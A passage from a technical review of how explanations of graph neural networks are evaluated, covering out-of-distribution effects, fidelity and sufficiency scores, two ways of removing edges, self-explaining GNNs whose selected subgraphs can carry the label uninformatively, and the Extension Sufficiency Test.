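In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) deliberately test GNNs on unfamiliar graphs, without deleting anything from them. They reason that a pattern that causes the label should predict it everywhere, so a model that concentrates on this pattern should do better on a different kind of graph. They train a new GNN with a penalty on the gradients of all nodes outside the explanation, which discourages the model from using those nodes. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage by which this model's accuracy on the unfamiliar graphs exceeds that of an ordinary GNN.

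In one study, researchers trained 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, with four architectures and eight explainers. They divided each dataset into quarters by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one quarter and tested on the others. The synthetic datasets are well designed because the negative graphs are copies of positive ones with one edge missing from each motif.

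With ground-truth explanations and a GAT, the EGS was positive in all 32 cases in the main comparison, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. These figures are too favourable because each is the best result among the three test quarters. If guidance had no effect and the errors were independent, the best of three would still be positive seven times out of eight. With a GIN, guidance lowered accuracy in two of the four quarters of one molecular dataset.

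On MUTAG, most explainers had a positive EGS, but it was well below the ground truth's, and Input×Gradient's was negative in two quarters. On the TRIANGLE dataset, many explainers scored exactly zero, but this had little to do with their quality. The procedure condenses an explainer's output into one common pattern of at least three nodes, and this pattern was often a simple path. Such paths occur all over the graph, so the procedure marked every node as important, no node received a penalty, and the training was the same as without guidance.

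The penalty can also miss nodes that a model uses. It sums the gradients of the log-probabilities of all classes. With two classes, these gradients cancel when the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, even if the output depends strongly on a node.

Even a perfect version of this score would not measure faithfulness. If a GNN has learned to count carbon atoms, as in the first section's example, guiding a new model towards the carbons will not help it on molecules of other sizes. The EGS would therefore favour an explainer that highlights the nitro group, even though this hides the GNN's reliance on carbons. Zhang and colleagues aim to find the causes of the label, which suits a chemist looking for the active part of a drug but not someone checking a trained model.

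### How often evaluations allow for unfamiliar graphs

Few evaluations use any of these repairs. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) tabulates the criteria used in 19 earlier works on GNN explanation and marks the tests that do not account for out-of-distribution graphs. Sixteen of the works measure sufficiency, but only two, by Funke and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, account for such graphs when doing so. Seven measure necessity, and only the work by Zheng and colleagues accounts for them in that test.

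The habit has continued since the first warnings. All four works in the table dated 2024 or later measure sufficiency, and three of them, including the comparison of twelve explainers by Longa and colleagues, do not address the problem. The table understates how many remedies exist because it is a selection that leaves out GInX-Eval, OAR and F-Fidelity. It is better evidence about the papers that introduce and compare explainers, which are the source of most published fidelity scores.

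Proszewska and Siddharth's framework, AIM, follows Zheng and colleagues. It measures sufficiency by sampling subgraphs that contain the explanation and counting how often the predicted class stays the same. Proszewska and Siddharth say only that this should reduce the problem of unfamiliar graphs. For each experiment without ground truth, they also try nine cut-offs and keep the one with the highest sum of sufficiency and necessity scores. This choice raises the reported scores, so a user who has to fix the cut-off in advance may get lower ones.

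## Whether faithfulness scores agree with one another

If faithfulness scores measure what a model relies on, they should rank explainers in much the same order as planted answers do, at least where the model has learned the planted pattern. Scores for the same property should also agree with one another. Some evidence suggests that the scores agree with planted answers, but they can disagree with one another, partly because "removing an edge" can mean two things.

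### Agreement with planted answers

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, adapted two scores from the theory of causal inference. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of graphs whose predicted class stays the same when the model receives only the explanation. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share whose predicted class changes when the explanation is removed. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

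$$F_{NS}=\frac{2\cdot PN\cdot PS}{PN+PS}$$

An explainer with a PN of 100% and a PS of 60% therefore gets 75%.

They compared this score with planted answers on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Mutag₀. Mutag₀ contains 2,301 molecules, selected so that a molecule is mutagenic exactly when it contains a benzene ring with a nitro group. They scored explanations against the planted answers using accuracy and F1, which combines the share of selected edges that are correct with the share of correct edges that the explainer selects. The table shows how closely the rankings of the explainers agree, using two rank correlations.

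| Dataset | $F_{NS}$ and F1 (Kendall / Spearman) | $F_{NS}$ and accuracy (Kendall / Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 0.79 |
| Tree-Cycles | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Mutag₀ | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 0.79 |

These correlations are high, but each comes from only four explainers. Two unrelated rankings of four methods agree completely one time in 24, and swapping a single pair of neighbours lowers Kendall's correlation from 1 to 0.67. CF², Tan and colleagues' own method, optimises sufficiency and necessity together, so its first place on $F_{NS}$ is unsurprising. The other three (GNNExplainer, its counterfactual variant CF-GNNExplainer, and Gem, which trains a network to generate explanations) are more informative. Their order by F1 differs on each dataset, and $F_{NS}$ ranked them in the same order as F1 every time, although only half a percentage point separated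 Gem from GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes.

The agreement comes entirely from the sufficiency score, PS, which on its own ranks the four explainers exactly as F1 does on all three datasets. PN ranks the three explainers other than CF² in the reverse of F1's order on BA-Shapes and Mutag₀, and it gives all four explainers 100% on Tree-Cycles. The results therefore support using PS, but not PN, as a substitute for a planted answer.

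These results also come from favourable conditions. The GCN was about 98% accurate on each of the three datasets, so it probably used something close to the planted pattern. Tan and colleagues conclude that the scores are trustworthy where no ground truth exists, but accuracy was only 69% on the NCI1 molecules and 71% on the CiteSeer citation network, their own examples of such data. Nobody knows whether the same agreement would hold there.

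### Two scores for sufficiency

Even two scores that both estimate sufficiency can favour different methods. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) scored the same explanations by unfaithfulness and by a version of Fid-. Unfaithfulness here compares the full lists of class probabilities, while this Fid- registers only changes in the predicted class. Lower is better for both. On BA-2Motifs, the self-explaining model PIGNN+T had the better unfaithfulness (0.03, against 0.13 for the model GISST), but GISST had the better Fid- (0.14 against 0.21).

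GISST's standard deviation over five runs was 0.16 on both scores, so both results are uncertain. The models' ranking on each score also reverses when they are judged by their improvement over random subgraphs of the same size. GISST improved unfaithfulness by 0.19 and PIGNN+T by 0.05, while for Fid- the improvements were 0.18 and 0.36.

A score based on classes can also reveal a problem that barely affects a score based on probabilities. On MUTAG, a third model, ProtGNN, had an unfaithfulness of 0.00 after rounding but a Fid- of 0.10. This can happen when many predicted probabilities are close to 0.5.

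### A common form for the scores

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, showed that the usual scores are all special cases of one pair of formulas. With $R$ for the explanation, $C$ for the rest of the graph and $f$ for the model's class probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R)=\mathbb E_{G'\sim p_R}\big[d(f(G),f(G'))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R)=\mathbb E_{G'\sim p_C}\big[d(f(G),f(G'))\big]$$

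The distribution $p_R$ generates altered graphs that keep the explanation, $p_C$ generates altered graphs that keep everything else, and $d$ measures how much the output changes. A sufficient explanation has a low Suf, and a necessary explanation has a high Nec. Fid-, for instance, results when $p_R$ deletes every edge and feature outside the explanation and $d$ is the change in the predicted class's probability. In the robust version, $p_R$ deletes only a random selection of the edges outside the explanation. For unfaithfulness, the edges stay in place and the features outside the explanation are set to zero.

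These choices can change an explanation's score from the best possible to the worst. Suppose a bank's model marks an account as suspicious if more than half of its trading partners are flagged. Account A has two partners, B and C, both flagged, and the explanation is the edge A–B. Deleting A–C leaves B as the only partner, so the model still marks A as suspicious. Setting C's flag to zero instead leaves one flagged partner out of two, which is not more than half, so the model no longer marks A as suspicious. The explanation is therefore fully sufficient according to Fid-, but completely insufficient according to a score that sets features to zero.

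Azzolin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Depending on the model and the graph, changing which altered graphs a score uses can change the result by as much as the full range of $d$. The proof starts with an explanation that is perfect on one set of altered graphs. It then defines a second score that puts all its weight on a graph outside that set, which contains the explanation but for which the model makes a different prediction. The proof requires little more than that such a graph exists, so scores can disagree for many models, but it doesn't show how often they do.

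The choice of $d$ matters less for perfect explanations. If $d$ is a true divergence, meaning it is zero only when the two lists of probabilities are identical, then an explanation that is perfectly sufficient for $d$ is perfectly sufficient for any other such $d$. But many scores depend only on the predicted class. If three classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the original graph and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on the altered one, the predicted class and its probability are unchanged, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is 0.22.

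In experiments, the disagreement was milder than the proposition allows. Azzolin and colleagues ranked three self-explaining models, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, by two versions of a sufficiency score, where higher is better. One version replaced the part of each graph outside the explanation with that of another graph and also deleted random edges, while the other only deleted random edges. On one split of the synthetic Motif2 dataset, LECI led GSAT by 81 to 78 with replacement, but GSAT led LECI by 84 to 82 with deletions alone. The order changed in two of six comparisons, both times between the top two models, and the gaps were mostly within the spread of the five runs. The experiment shows that the scores can order close competitors differently, but not that they commonly reverse large differences.

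Even if faithfulness scores agreed that an explanation was faithful, they could still be wrong. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (2026) reports that most of these scores can miss explanations that are unrelated to how a model infers its labels.

### Necessity scores that ignore padding

Azzolin and colleagues prove that the necessity scores Fid+, PN and the robust version of Fid+ do not depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. This defect may partly explain PN's poor results in the comparison with planted answers.

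Suppose a one-layer model classifies a node at the end of a long chain. Only the nearest edge can affect the prediction. Removing that edge has the same effect as removing the whole chain, so neither Fid+ nor PN distinguishes an explanation containing only that edge from one containing the whole chain. The robust version deletes each selected edge with a fixed probability, say 0.1, so it deletes the relevant edge with probability 0.1 however many others the explanation includes. On Tree-Cycles, only 57% of the edges Gem selected belonged to the planted cycles, yet its PN was 100%.

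To fix this, they delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation. If that number is one, the chance of deleting the relevant edge is 1 in 2 for a two-edge explanation and 1 in 10 for a ten-edge one, so padding lowers the score. They set the number as a proportion of the average graph size in the dataset. If it depended on the size of the explanation, padding would again not lower the score, and if it depended on the size of the individual graph, the same explanation could score differently in a small graph and a large one.

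In a test of GSAT on Motif2, the explanation kept either the top 30% or the top 90% of the edges. The robust Fid+ was 18 for the small explanation and 21 for the large one, while the new score fell from 54 to 34. The new score does penalise size, as intended, but the deletion budget was 30% of the average graph size. In an average graph, this removes all of the small explanation but only a third of the large one, so the new score's two values come from a complete deletion and a partial one.

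### When only the whole graph scores perfectly

An obvious response to imperfect scores is to optimise explanations until they are perfect. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for some models this leads to useless explanations. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output and every change to the explanation does. Their proposition has these conditions:

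- The task is binary classification.
- The GNN has $L$ layers and is injective, meaning that any change to the part of the graph it uses changes its output.
- The alterations may remove or change nodes, edges and features, but may not add new ones.
- The measure $d$ is either a divergence between the two lists of probabilities or the difference in the predicted class's probability.
- If the task is to classify nodes, each node collects information only from its neighbours.

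For node classification, an explanation is then strictly faithful if and only if it is the node's entire neighbourhood up to $L$ steps away. For graph classification, it must be the whole graph. An explanation that left out any part of the neighbourhood or graph would not be sufficient, because by injectivity, changing that part would change the output.

A strictly faithful explanation does not depend on what the model learned. Two models with the same number of layers would have the same explanation for a node even if they made opposite predictions for it, so a user would learn nothing about either model from the explanation.

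Injectivity is a demanding condition. The sum in a GIN helps distinguish different neighbourhoods, but the proof requires every difference to affect the final probabilities. The flag model from the first section is not injective, because its cap prevents the second flag from changing the output. The proposition also excludes scores based on the predicted class, such as PS and PN, since a small change in confidence usually leaves the class unchanged. If additions are allowed, there may be no strictly faithful explanation, because adding the other class's motif could change the prediction.

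Azzolin and colleagues point out that one can give up strict faithfulness and look for explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the whole region.

Self-explaining GNNs are an exception to the proposition. They can have small, strictly faithful explanations if the part that selects the explanation keeps picking the same subgraph when the rest of the graph changes, and if the part that makes the prediction is injective and uses nothing outside that subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues modified several existing models to bring them closer to meeting these conditions. Weighting the final readout towards the explanation raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Forcing the edge scores to be exactly 0 or 1 was riskier, reducing GSAT's accuracy on one split of Motif2 from 92% to 53%.

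They also found evidence that these scores capture something about a model's behaviour. Some self-explaining models are designed to find the pattern that determines the label in every kind of graph, so that they keep working on unfamiliar graphs. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, those that scored higher on a combined measure of faithfulness and plausibility tended to have a smaller difference between familiar and unfamiliar graphs in the probability they gave the correct class (correlation −0.83, $p=0.01$). Because the measure combines the two, the correlation does not show how much faithfulness contributes.

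### Two ways to remove an edge

Two evaluators that use the same formula and remove the same edges may still change the model's computation in different ways. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes structural deletion from message suppression. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the edges, such as neighbour counts and attention weights. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero.

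Suppose a node averages messages of 3, 6 and 9 from three neighbours and gets 6. An evaluator then removes the edges that carry the 3 and the 6. Structural deletion leaves one neighbour, whose message now has a weight of 1, so the node gets 9. Message suppression keeps the surviving message's weight at 1/3, so the node gets 3. Removing the same two edges raises the result by 3 under structural deletion and lowers it by 3 under message suppression, so even the sign of the deletion score depends on the method. In the bank example above, setting C's flag to zero has the effect of suppressing its message.

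Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions give the same output for every graph, every setting of the learned weights and every set of removed edges if three conditions hold:

1. In every layer, adding messages of zero does not change the combined message. This is true of a sum but not of an average.
2. In every layer, the weights of the remaining messages do not depend on which edges are present.
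3. The readout uses only the final numbers at the nodes.

Under these conditions, two runs with the same values at every node before a layer also have the same values after it, and this holds through each later layer to the output. A GIN with a plain sum satisfies the conditions. A GCN does not, because its weights depend on neighbour counts, and neither does GATv2, a revised form of the GAT, because its attention weights must sum to one.

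The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a layer that multiplies every message by the number of neighbours and then takes the average violates the first two conditions, but the two operations cancel and leave a plain sum. In the first layer of a model that sums its weighted messages, the difference between the interventions comes entirely from the remaining messages, because the removed ones contribute nothing under either intervention.

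### Crossing the two interventions

Many explainers also remove or weaken edges while searching for an explanation, so they face the same choice as the evaluator. The GNNExplainer in the PyTorch Geometric library, for instance, multiplies messages by its mask after the model has computed the normalisation. Di Mauro and colleagues asked whether an explainer does better when the evaluator uses the same intervention.

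They built two versions of Integrated Gradients that score edges, one based on structural deletion and the other on message suppression, and evaluated both rankings under both interventions. For each ranking they removed the top 10% of edges, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, and recorded how far the raw score of the predicted class fell. The area under this curve is the deletion score, $F$. With the ranking's intervention as the first letter and the evaluator's as the second (S for structural, M for message), they computed

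$$C_S=F_{SS}-F_{MS},\qquad C_M=F_{MM}-F_{SM},\qquad D=C_S+C_M$$

$C_S$ is the structural ranking's lead under structural deletion, and $C_M$ is the message ranking's lead under message suppression. If the choice of evaluator made no difference, $D$ would be zero. If both leads are positive, each ranking wins under its own intervention, so the choice of evaluator determines which ranking wins.

The experiment covered 22 combinations of dataset and architecture, with 40 trained models for each (ten random seeds at four depths). In the nine combinations with a GIN, the two evaluations differed by less than 0.00001, as the theorem predicts. This agreement is a useful control, because a programming error in either intervention would probably have produced a larger difference. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded the models trained on the Tox21 toxicity dataset because they gave nearly the same answer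 for every molecule. That left eight combinations with a GCN and three with GATv2.

$D$ was positive in 10 of these 11, and in nine of them each ranking did better under its own intervention. The table shows five of the 11 and the results of the same test on two versions of GNNExplainer.

| Dataset and model | Integrated Gradients: $C_S$ | Integrated Gradients: $C_M$ | GNNExplainer: $C_S$ | GNNExplainer: $C_M$ |
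|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | 1.38 | −0.32 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | −0.14 | −0.71 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The advantage of a matching intervention is to be expected, because the scores in each version of Integrated Gradients add up to the change in output under that version's own intervention. It is still a problem when comparing explainers, because if one works on messages and another on the graph's structure, an evaluator's choice of intervention can unintentionally favour one of them. The experiment compares two versions of a single method, so it does not show how often this would reverse the order of two different explainers.

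Two datasets were exceptions. On Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two houses, $D$ was positive, but the message ranking did better under both interventions. On BA-2Motifs, $D$ was −0.26 with a confidence interval that included zero, and the estimates ranged from +0.43 for two-layer models to −0.92 for four-layer models.

The results also depend on what the evaluator measures and removes. When Di Mauro and colleagues used the predicted class's probability instead of its raw score, $D$ became positive on BA-2Motifs and was no longer clearly positive on another synthetic dataset. Most software stores an undirected edge as two arrows, one in each direction, and Di Mauro and colleagues removed arrows individually in their main experiment. When they removed both arrows together, $D$ was positive and each ranking did best under its own intervention in all 11 combinations.

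### Weaker results for GNNExplainer

With GNNExplainer, each version did best under its own intervention in only four of the 11 combinations. On BA-MultiShapes, each version did worse under its own intervention, the opposite of the result for Integrated Gradients. GNNExplainer often ranked the edges differently when Di Mauro and colleagues restarted it on the same graph, and in a separate pilot the rankings had not reliably settled after 1,600 optimisation steps. They describe this part of the study as exploratory.

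A simpler test avoids some of this difficulty by scoring one ranking from the standard GNNExplainer under both interventions. With raw scores, the results differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations, five in favour of message suppression and two in favour of structural deletion. With probabilities, they differed in nine. On BA-2Motifs, the same ranking scored higher under message suppression with raw scores but higher under structural deletion with probabilities. These counts are not corrected for testing many combinations, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance.

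Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that either intervention is correct or that a larger deletion score means a better explanation. Structural deletion can create impossible molecules, and message suppression can put the model into internal states that never occurred in training. The repairs for unfamiliar graphs in the previous section do not establish which intervention is correct. The study covers only graph classification. All three GATv2 combinations use molecules, so the study cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. The researchers chose their main measure after an earlier run, which they discarded, but before they saw the final results.

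### What an evaluation has to report

The question being asked sometimes determines which intervention to use. If a bank wants to know whether an account would still look suspicious if a transaction had never taken place, structural deletion is the right test, because the account would have had one fewer partner. If a developer wants to know whether the model used information that arrived through that transaction, message suppression is more suitable. When the question doesn't determine the choice, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting both.

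They also ask evaluators to state which output they measured, for which class, and whether they removed single arrows or whole edges. Azzolin and colleagues also want evaluators to report the set of altered graphs and the measure of change, and warn that a bank that withholds these details could choose the ones that make its explanations look good. For high-stakes uses, they suggest strict tests, which allow any change to the rest of the graph. They suggest looser tests, which only delete parts of the rest of the graph, where nobody is likely to manipulate the input. Evaluators should also report the size of the explanation and the score of a random explanation of the same size.

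A Fid+ score of 0.40 should therefore be reported with the deletion procedure and a random baseline. For example, deleting the top 10% of bonds, in both directions and with all weights recomputed, lowered the probability of the originally predicted class by 0.40 on average, while deleting the same number of random bonds lowered it by 0.25.

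## Models that explain themselves

Designers of self-explaining GNNs try to make such tests unnecessary by making the explanation a step in the prediction. A selector $e$ scores the nodes or edges of a graph $G$ and picks a subgraph $R$, and a predictor $g$ computes the label from $R$:

$$R=e(G),\qquad f(G)=g(R)$$

The explanation is called faithful by design because the predictor receives only $R$. But the selector receives the whole graph, so its choice can depend on nodes that it leaves out, and the predictor can use the choice itself as information.

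### How the selector keeps the explanation small

Without a limit, a selector could return the whole graph every time. GISST and SMGNN therefore penalise the average score, and DIR keeps a fixed share of the graph. Miao, Liu and Li, who introduced GSAT in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022), argue against limits on size because the relevant parts of a graph vary too much. In molecules, for example, the groups linked to low solubility range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbons. GSAT limits information instead. It gives each node or edge a score $p$, the probability of keeping it, and adds a cost proportional to

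$$p\log\frac{p}{r}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

where $r$ is a default value that the developer chooses. If $r$ is 0.7, a score of 0.7 costs nothing, a score of 1 costs 0.36 and a score of 0 costs 1.20. Nodes that the model doesn't need therefore drift towards 0.7, not towards 0.

Nodes left out of an explanation can still affect the prediction, which weakens the argument that these models' explanations are reliable by design. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues set the default node score, $r$, to 0.7 on three of their four datasets. Their models multiply the numbers representing each node by its score, so a node with the default score still reaches the predictor at 70% strength. The user does not see that node because the displayed explanation includes only nodes with scores above 0.9.

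### Comparisons with random subgraphs

In an early check of the claim, Christiansen and colleagues compared the explanations of four self-explaining models with random subgraphs of the same size, using unfaithfulness, Fid- and Fid+. One model, GISST, selects a subgraph. The other three, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, compare the input with learned prototypes and translate the matching prototypes back into a subgraph.

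They report 42 such comparisons, and the random subgraph scored at least as well in 15 of them. The worst case was PIGNN+P on BA-2Motifs, where the model classified every graph correctly. Removing its explanation changed whether the prediction was correct for only 1% of the graphs, while removing a random subgraph did so for 50%. On BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, the same model's explanations beat the random subgraphs on all three scores.

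Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the prototype models' explanations may be exact in terms of prototypes but lose accuracy when translated into nodes and edges. This can't explain GISST's results, since GISST has no prototypes and did worse than random on all three scores on BBBP. The evidence is preliminary, though. GISST's results varied a lot between runs, and the study's version of MUTAG has only 188 molecules, so each test set held about 19. All three scores also come from deletion tests, so graphs unlike the training data may have affected them.

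### What the training objective rewards

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, worked out which subgraphs these models aim for. They define a trivial explanation as a smallest subgraph for which the model predicts the same label as for the whole graph. Their theorem covers GISST, GSAT and two related models, and it has three conditions:

- The model's predictions are always correct.
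- The selector's scores take only two values, one for "selected" and one for "not selected".
- The predictor would also give the true label if it received the whole graph.

The training objective then reaches its minimum exactly when every explanation is trivial. When predictions are perfect, the error term can't fall further, and the remaining term grows with the size of the subgraph.

A trivial explanation, the smallest subgraph with the same label as the whole graph, suits tasks that depend on a motif. If a graph is positive because it contains a triangle, its trivial explanation is a triangle, and adding back any other part of the graph doesn't change the label. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove this for every rule that only requires some pattern to exist, but the result doesn't cover negative graphs. If a graph has no triangle, a single node is a trivial explanation, since it has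 no triangle either.

For other rules, a trivial explanation can give almost no information. One model might label a graph positive if it has at least one edge, and another if every node has at least one edge. Both models label a triangle positive, and any single edge is a trivial explanation for either model. A user who sees that edge can't tell which rule the model follows. In a graph where $u_1$ and $u_2$ share an edge and $u_3$ stands alone, the second model's label is negative. All three nodes are equally valid explanations of that label, not just $u_3$ as one would expect, because any single node has no edges once it is separated from the rest of the graph.

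Trivial explanations can also fail the test of necessity completely. If the rule is "at least one edge" and the graph is a triangle, deleting the explanation's one edge leaves two others, so the label stays the same. This is the problem of redundant evidence from the flag model, and here the training objective favours such explanations.

### How a selection can carry the label

The last condition in the list above requires the predictor to have learned the real task. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues dropped this condition and found a much worse kind of explanation that also minimises the objective.

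Their example is a synthetic dataset called RBGV. Each graph has up to 100 red and blue nodes, connected at random, and its label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, both without edges. These two nodes are the same in every graph, so they contain no information about the label.

In a graph with 52 blue nodes, 48 red nodes, one violet node and one green node, the selector counts more blue nodes than red and returns the violet node. If there had been at least as many red nodes as blue, it would have returned the green node. The predictor has learned that violet means "positive" and green means "negative", so it is always right. But the explanation gives the user the violet node as the reason the graph is positive, and leaves out all the red and blue nodes that determined the answer.

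The theorem says that such a model can be optimal. It makes these assumptions:

- The graph completely determines its label.
- The selector's scores take only two values, as before.
- The explanation contains at least one node.
- There is a set of nodes, one for each class, that all occur in every graph. In RBGV these are the green and violet nodes.

The training objective can then reach its lowest possible expected value with a selector that returns the node assigned to the correct class and a predictor that translates this node back into the class. This result covers the models GSAT, SMGNN, LRI, CAL and GMT-lin.

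In the proof for SMGNN, the predictions are perfect, so the error term is zero, and the scores are all 0 or 1, so the entropy penalty is also zero. That leaves only the size penalty, which is $\lambda/|V|$ for each selected node, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.4, which the researchers used on RBGV, and a graph of 102 nodes, the penalty is 0.004 for marking only the violet node and 0.2 for marking all 52 blue nodes.

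A selector that returned one blue node for "positive" and one red node for "negative" would have the same loss as the one that uses violet and green. Its explanations would look more sensible, but they would be no better in a graph that contains both colours, because a blue node is available whatever the answer and only the selector's choice of node conveys the label. Swapping the roles of green and violet doesn't change the loss either, so two equally good models can give opposite explanations for the same graph.

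A second theorem extends the result to larger subgraphs that need not occur in every graph. The models can then select uninformative subgraphs over informative ones, as long as the uninformative ones are no larger. Both theorems show only that such solutions exist and that the objective does not rule them out. Experiments are needed to establish whether training finds these solutions, and they require a test that can detect them.

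### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Most existing scores allow only one kind of change to the graph. For example, the robust version of Fid- removes edges, which does not change the number of red or blue nodes. Necessity scores have a different weakness. The predictor infers the label from the marked node, so removing that node changes the output whether or not the node is meaningful.

The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) allows any deletion outside the explanation and records the largest change in the output:

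$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\,g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $G'$ is any subgraph of the original graph that contains the explanation, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. The evaluator runs the whole model, including the selector, on $G'$. In the RBGV example, deleting enough blue nodes makes the selector switch from violet to green, which shows that the prediction depended on nodes outside the explanation.

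The evaluator draws 50 random samples of $G'$ because there are too many possible graphs to try them all. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then keeps each remaining edge outside the explanation with the same probability. The test rejects the explanation if, on any of the 50 graphs, the model predicts a different class or has very low confidence in its prediction.

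Azzolin, Teso and colleagues deliberately produced accurate models with uninformative explanations, as well as explanations that contained everything relevant. A good test should reject the first kind of explanation and accept the second. The table gives the percentage of explanations that each test rejected, as a range over SMGNN, GSAT and DIR. MNISTsp contains images of handwritten digits converted into graphs of image patches. SST2P contains short texts labelled by sentiment, each with one comma and one full stop added as separate nodes. "Rest swapped" is a sufficiency score computed by replacing everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph.

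| Explanations | Fid- | Robust Fid- | Fid+ | Rest swapped | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative, RBGV | 12–32 | 0–11 | 15–27 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Uninformative, MNISTsp | 65–93 | 99 | 38–58 | 99 | 100 |
| Uninformative, MUTAG | 21–70 | 70–75 | 4–5 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Uninformative, SST2P | 8–51 | 4–14 | 9–44 | 7–14 | 49–62 |
| Complete, RBGV | 1 | 0–1 | not reported | 76–93 | 1 |
| Complete, MNISTsp | 1–22 | 1–15 | not reported | 35–86 | 1–7 |

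EST is the only test in the table that rejects a large share of the uninformative explanations on every dataset. Swapping the rest of the graph rejects slightly more of them on MUTAG, but it also rejects most of the complete explanations, so its high scores mean little. Fid+ accepts about 95% of the uninformative explanations on MUTAG. Part of EST's lead comes from having 50 chances to change a prediction, while Fid- and Fid+ make a single deletion each.

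EST still misses half of the uninformative explanations on RBGV, probably because it samples at random. If a graph has 52 blue nodes and 48 red ones, a random half of the nodes has a 38% chance of containing at least as many red nodes as blue, so 50 draws are almost certain to include such a sample. With 60 blue and 40 red, the chance per draw is 2.8%, and 50 draws include one about three times in four. With 70 and 30, they include one about once in 500 times. Raising the number of draws to 1,000 increased the rejection rate for GSAT on RBGV to only about 65%. An evaluator could improve the test by always including the graph with everything outside the explanation deleted, which would expose the violet node as an uninformative explanation.

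A plausible explanation can omit just as much. In another such experiment on the digits, the explanations matched the digit and its surroundings almost perfectly. But the models also relied on two coloured patches that the explanations left out, and swapping the colours reduced accuracy from about 100% to under 4%. EST rejected just over half of these explanations, while the robust version of Fid- rejected none of SMGNN's and 16% of GSAT's.

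### False alarms and redundancy

EST has the same difficulty with unfamiliar graphs as other deletion tests, and it is worse in one respect because it breaks molecules into fragments. An edge between two nodes outside the explanation survives only if both nodes and the edge itself are kept, which happens one time in eight. If the model then changes its answer, the cause may be the fragments rather than a fault in the explanation. Because EST takes the largest change, one strange fragment is enough to make the explanation look faulty.

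Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept that EST can reject good explanations because they consider these false alarms less harmful than misleading explanations that pass. They measured false alarms on RBGV and MNISTsp, where they knew what a complete explanation had to contain, and found few. They have no such figure for MUTAG, so nobody knows how many good explanations of molecules EST would reject. This makes the rejection rates of 94 to 97% on MUTAG harder to interpret than the similar rates on MNISTsp.

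EST also cannot detect redundancy. An explanation that adds irrelevant nodes to the relevant ones passes, and the whole graph always passes because nothing is left to delete.

### What ordinary training produced

The researchers then trained the same kinds of model in the ordinary way, with settings that favoured small explanations. They left out DIR on two datasets because its accuracy was too low. The table shows the percentage of explanations that EST rejected.

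| Dataset | GSAT | SMGNN | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 59.3 | 86.8 | 70.2 |
| MNISTsp | 2.4 | 99.5 | – |
| MUTAG | 64.5 | 75.2 | – |
| SST2P | 0.0 | 4.3 | 49.5 |

On MNISTsp, SMGNN recognised 87% of the digits while its explanations highlighted the background. Its explanations had an AUC of 0.43 when measured against the digit, worse than random scores. GSAT's explanations on the same data highlighted the digit, with an AUC of 0.83. On RBGV, SMGNN and DIR highlighted the green and violet nodes, as in the worked example. On SST2P, DIR highlighted punctuation and words like "the", although it falls outside the theorem.

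A rejection on its own shows only that the explanation is insufficient. A selector that returned one blue node would also be rejected on RBGV. The claim that the models used uninformative nodes as signals rests on both the rejection rates and the examples the researchers inspected.

The training settings matter a great deal. For SMGNN, the researchers raised the penalties on size and uncertainty to 100 times their standard values on MNISTsp and MUTAG, and raised the penalty on uncertainty tenfold on RBGV. They kept the standard settings on SST2P, where SMGNN's explanations highlighted emotional words and EST rejected only 4.3% of them. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the datasets also differ in other ways, but it suggests that the 99.5% figure reflects the demand for very small explanations as much as a property of SMGNN. The researchers used GSAT's standard settings throughout,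 and EST still rejected about 60% of its explanations on RBGV and MUTAG.

GSAT got a perfect result on SST2P because it returned the entire graph as the explanation for every text, which left nothing for EST to delete.

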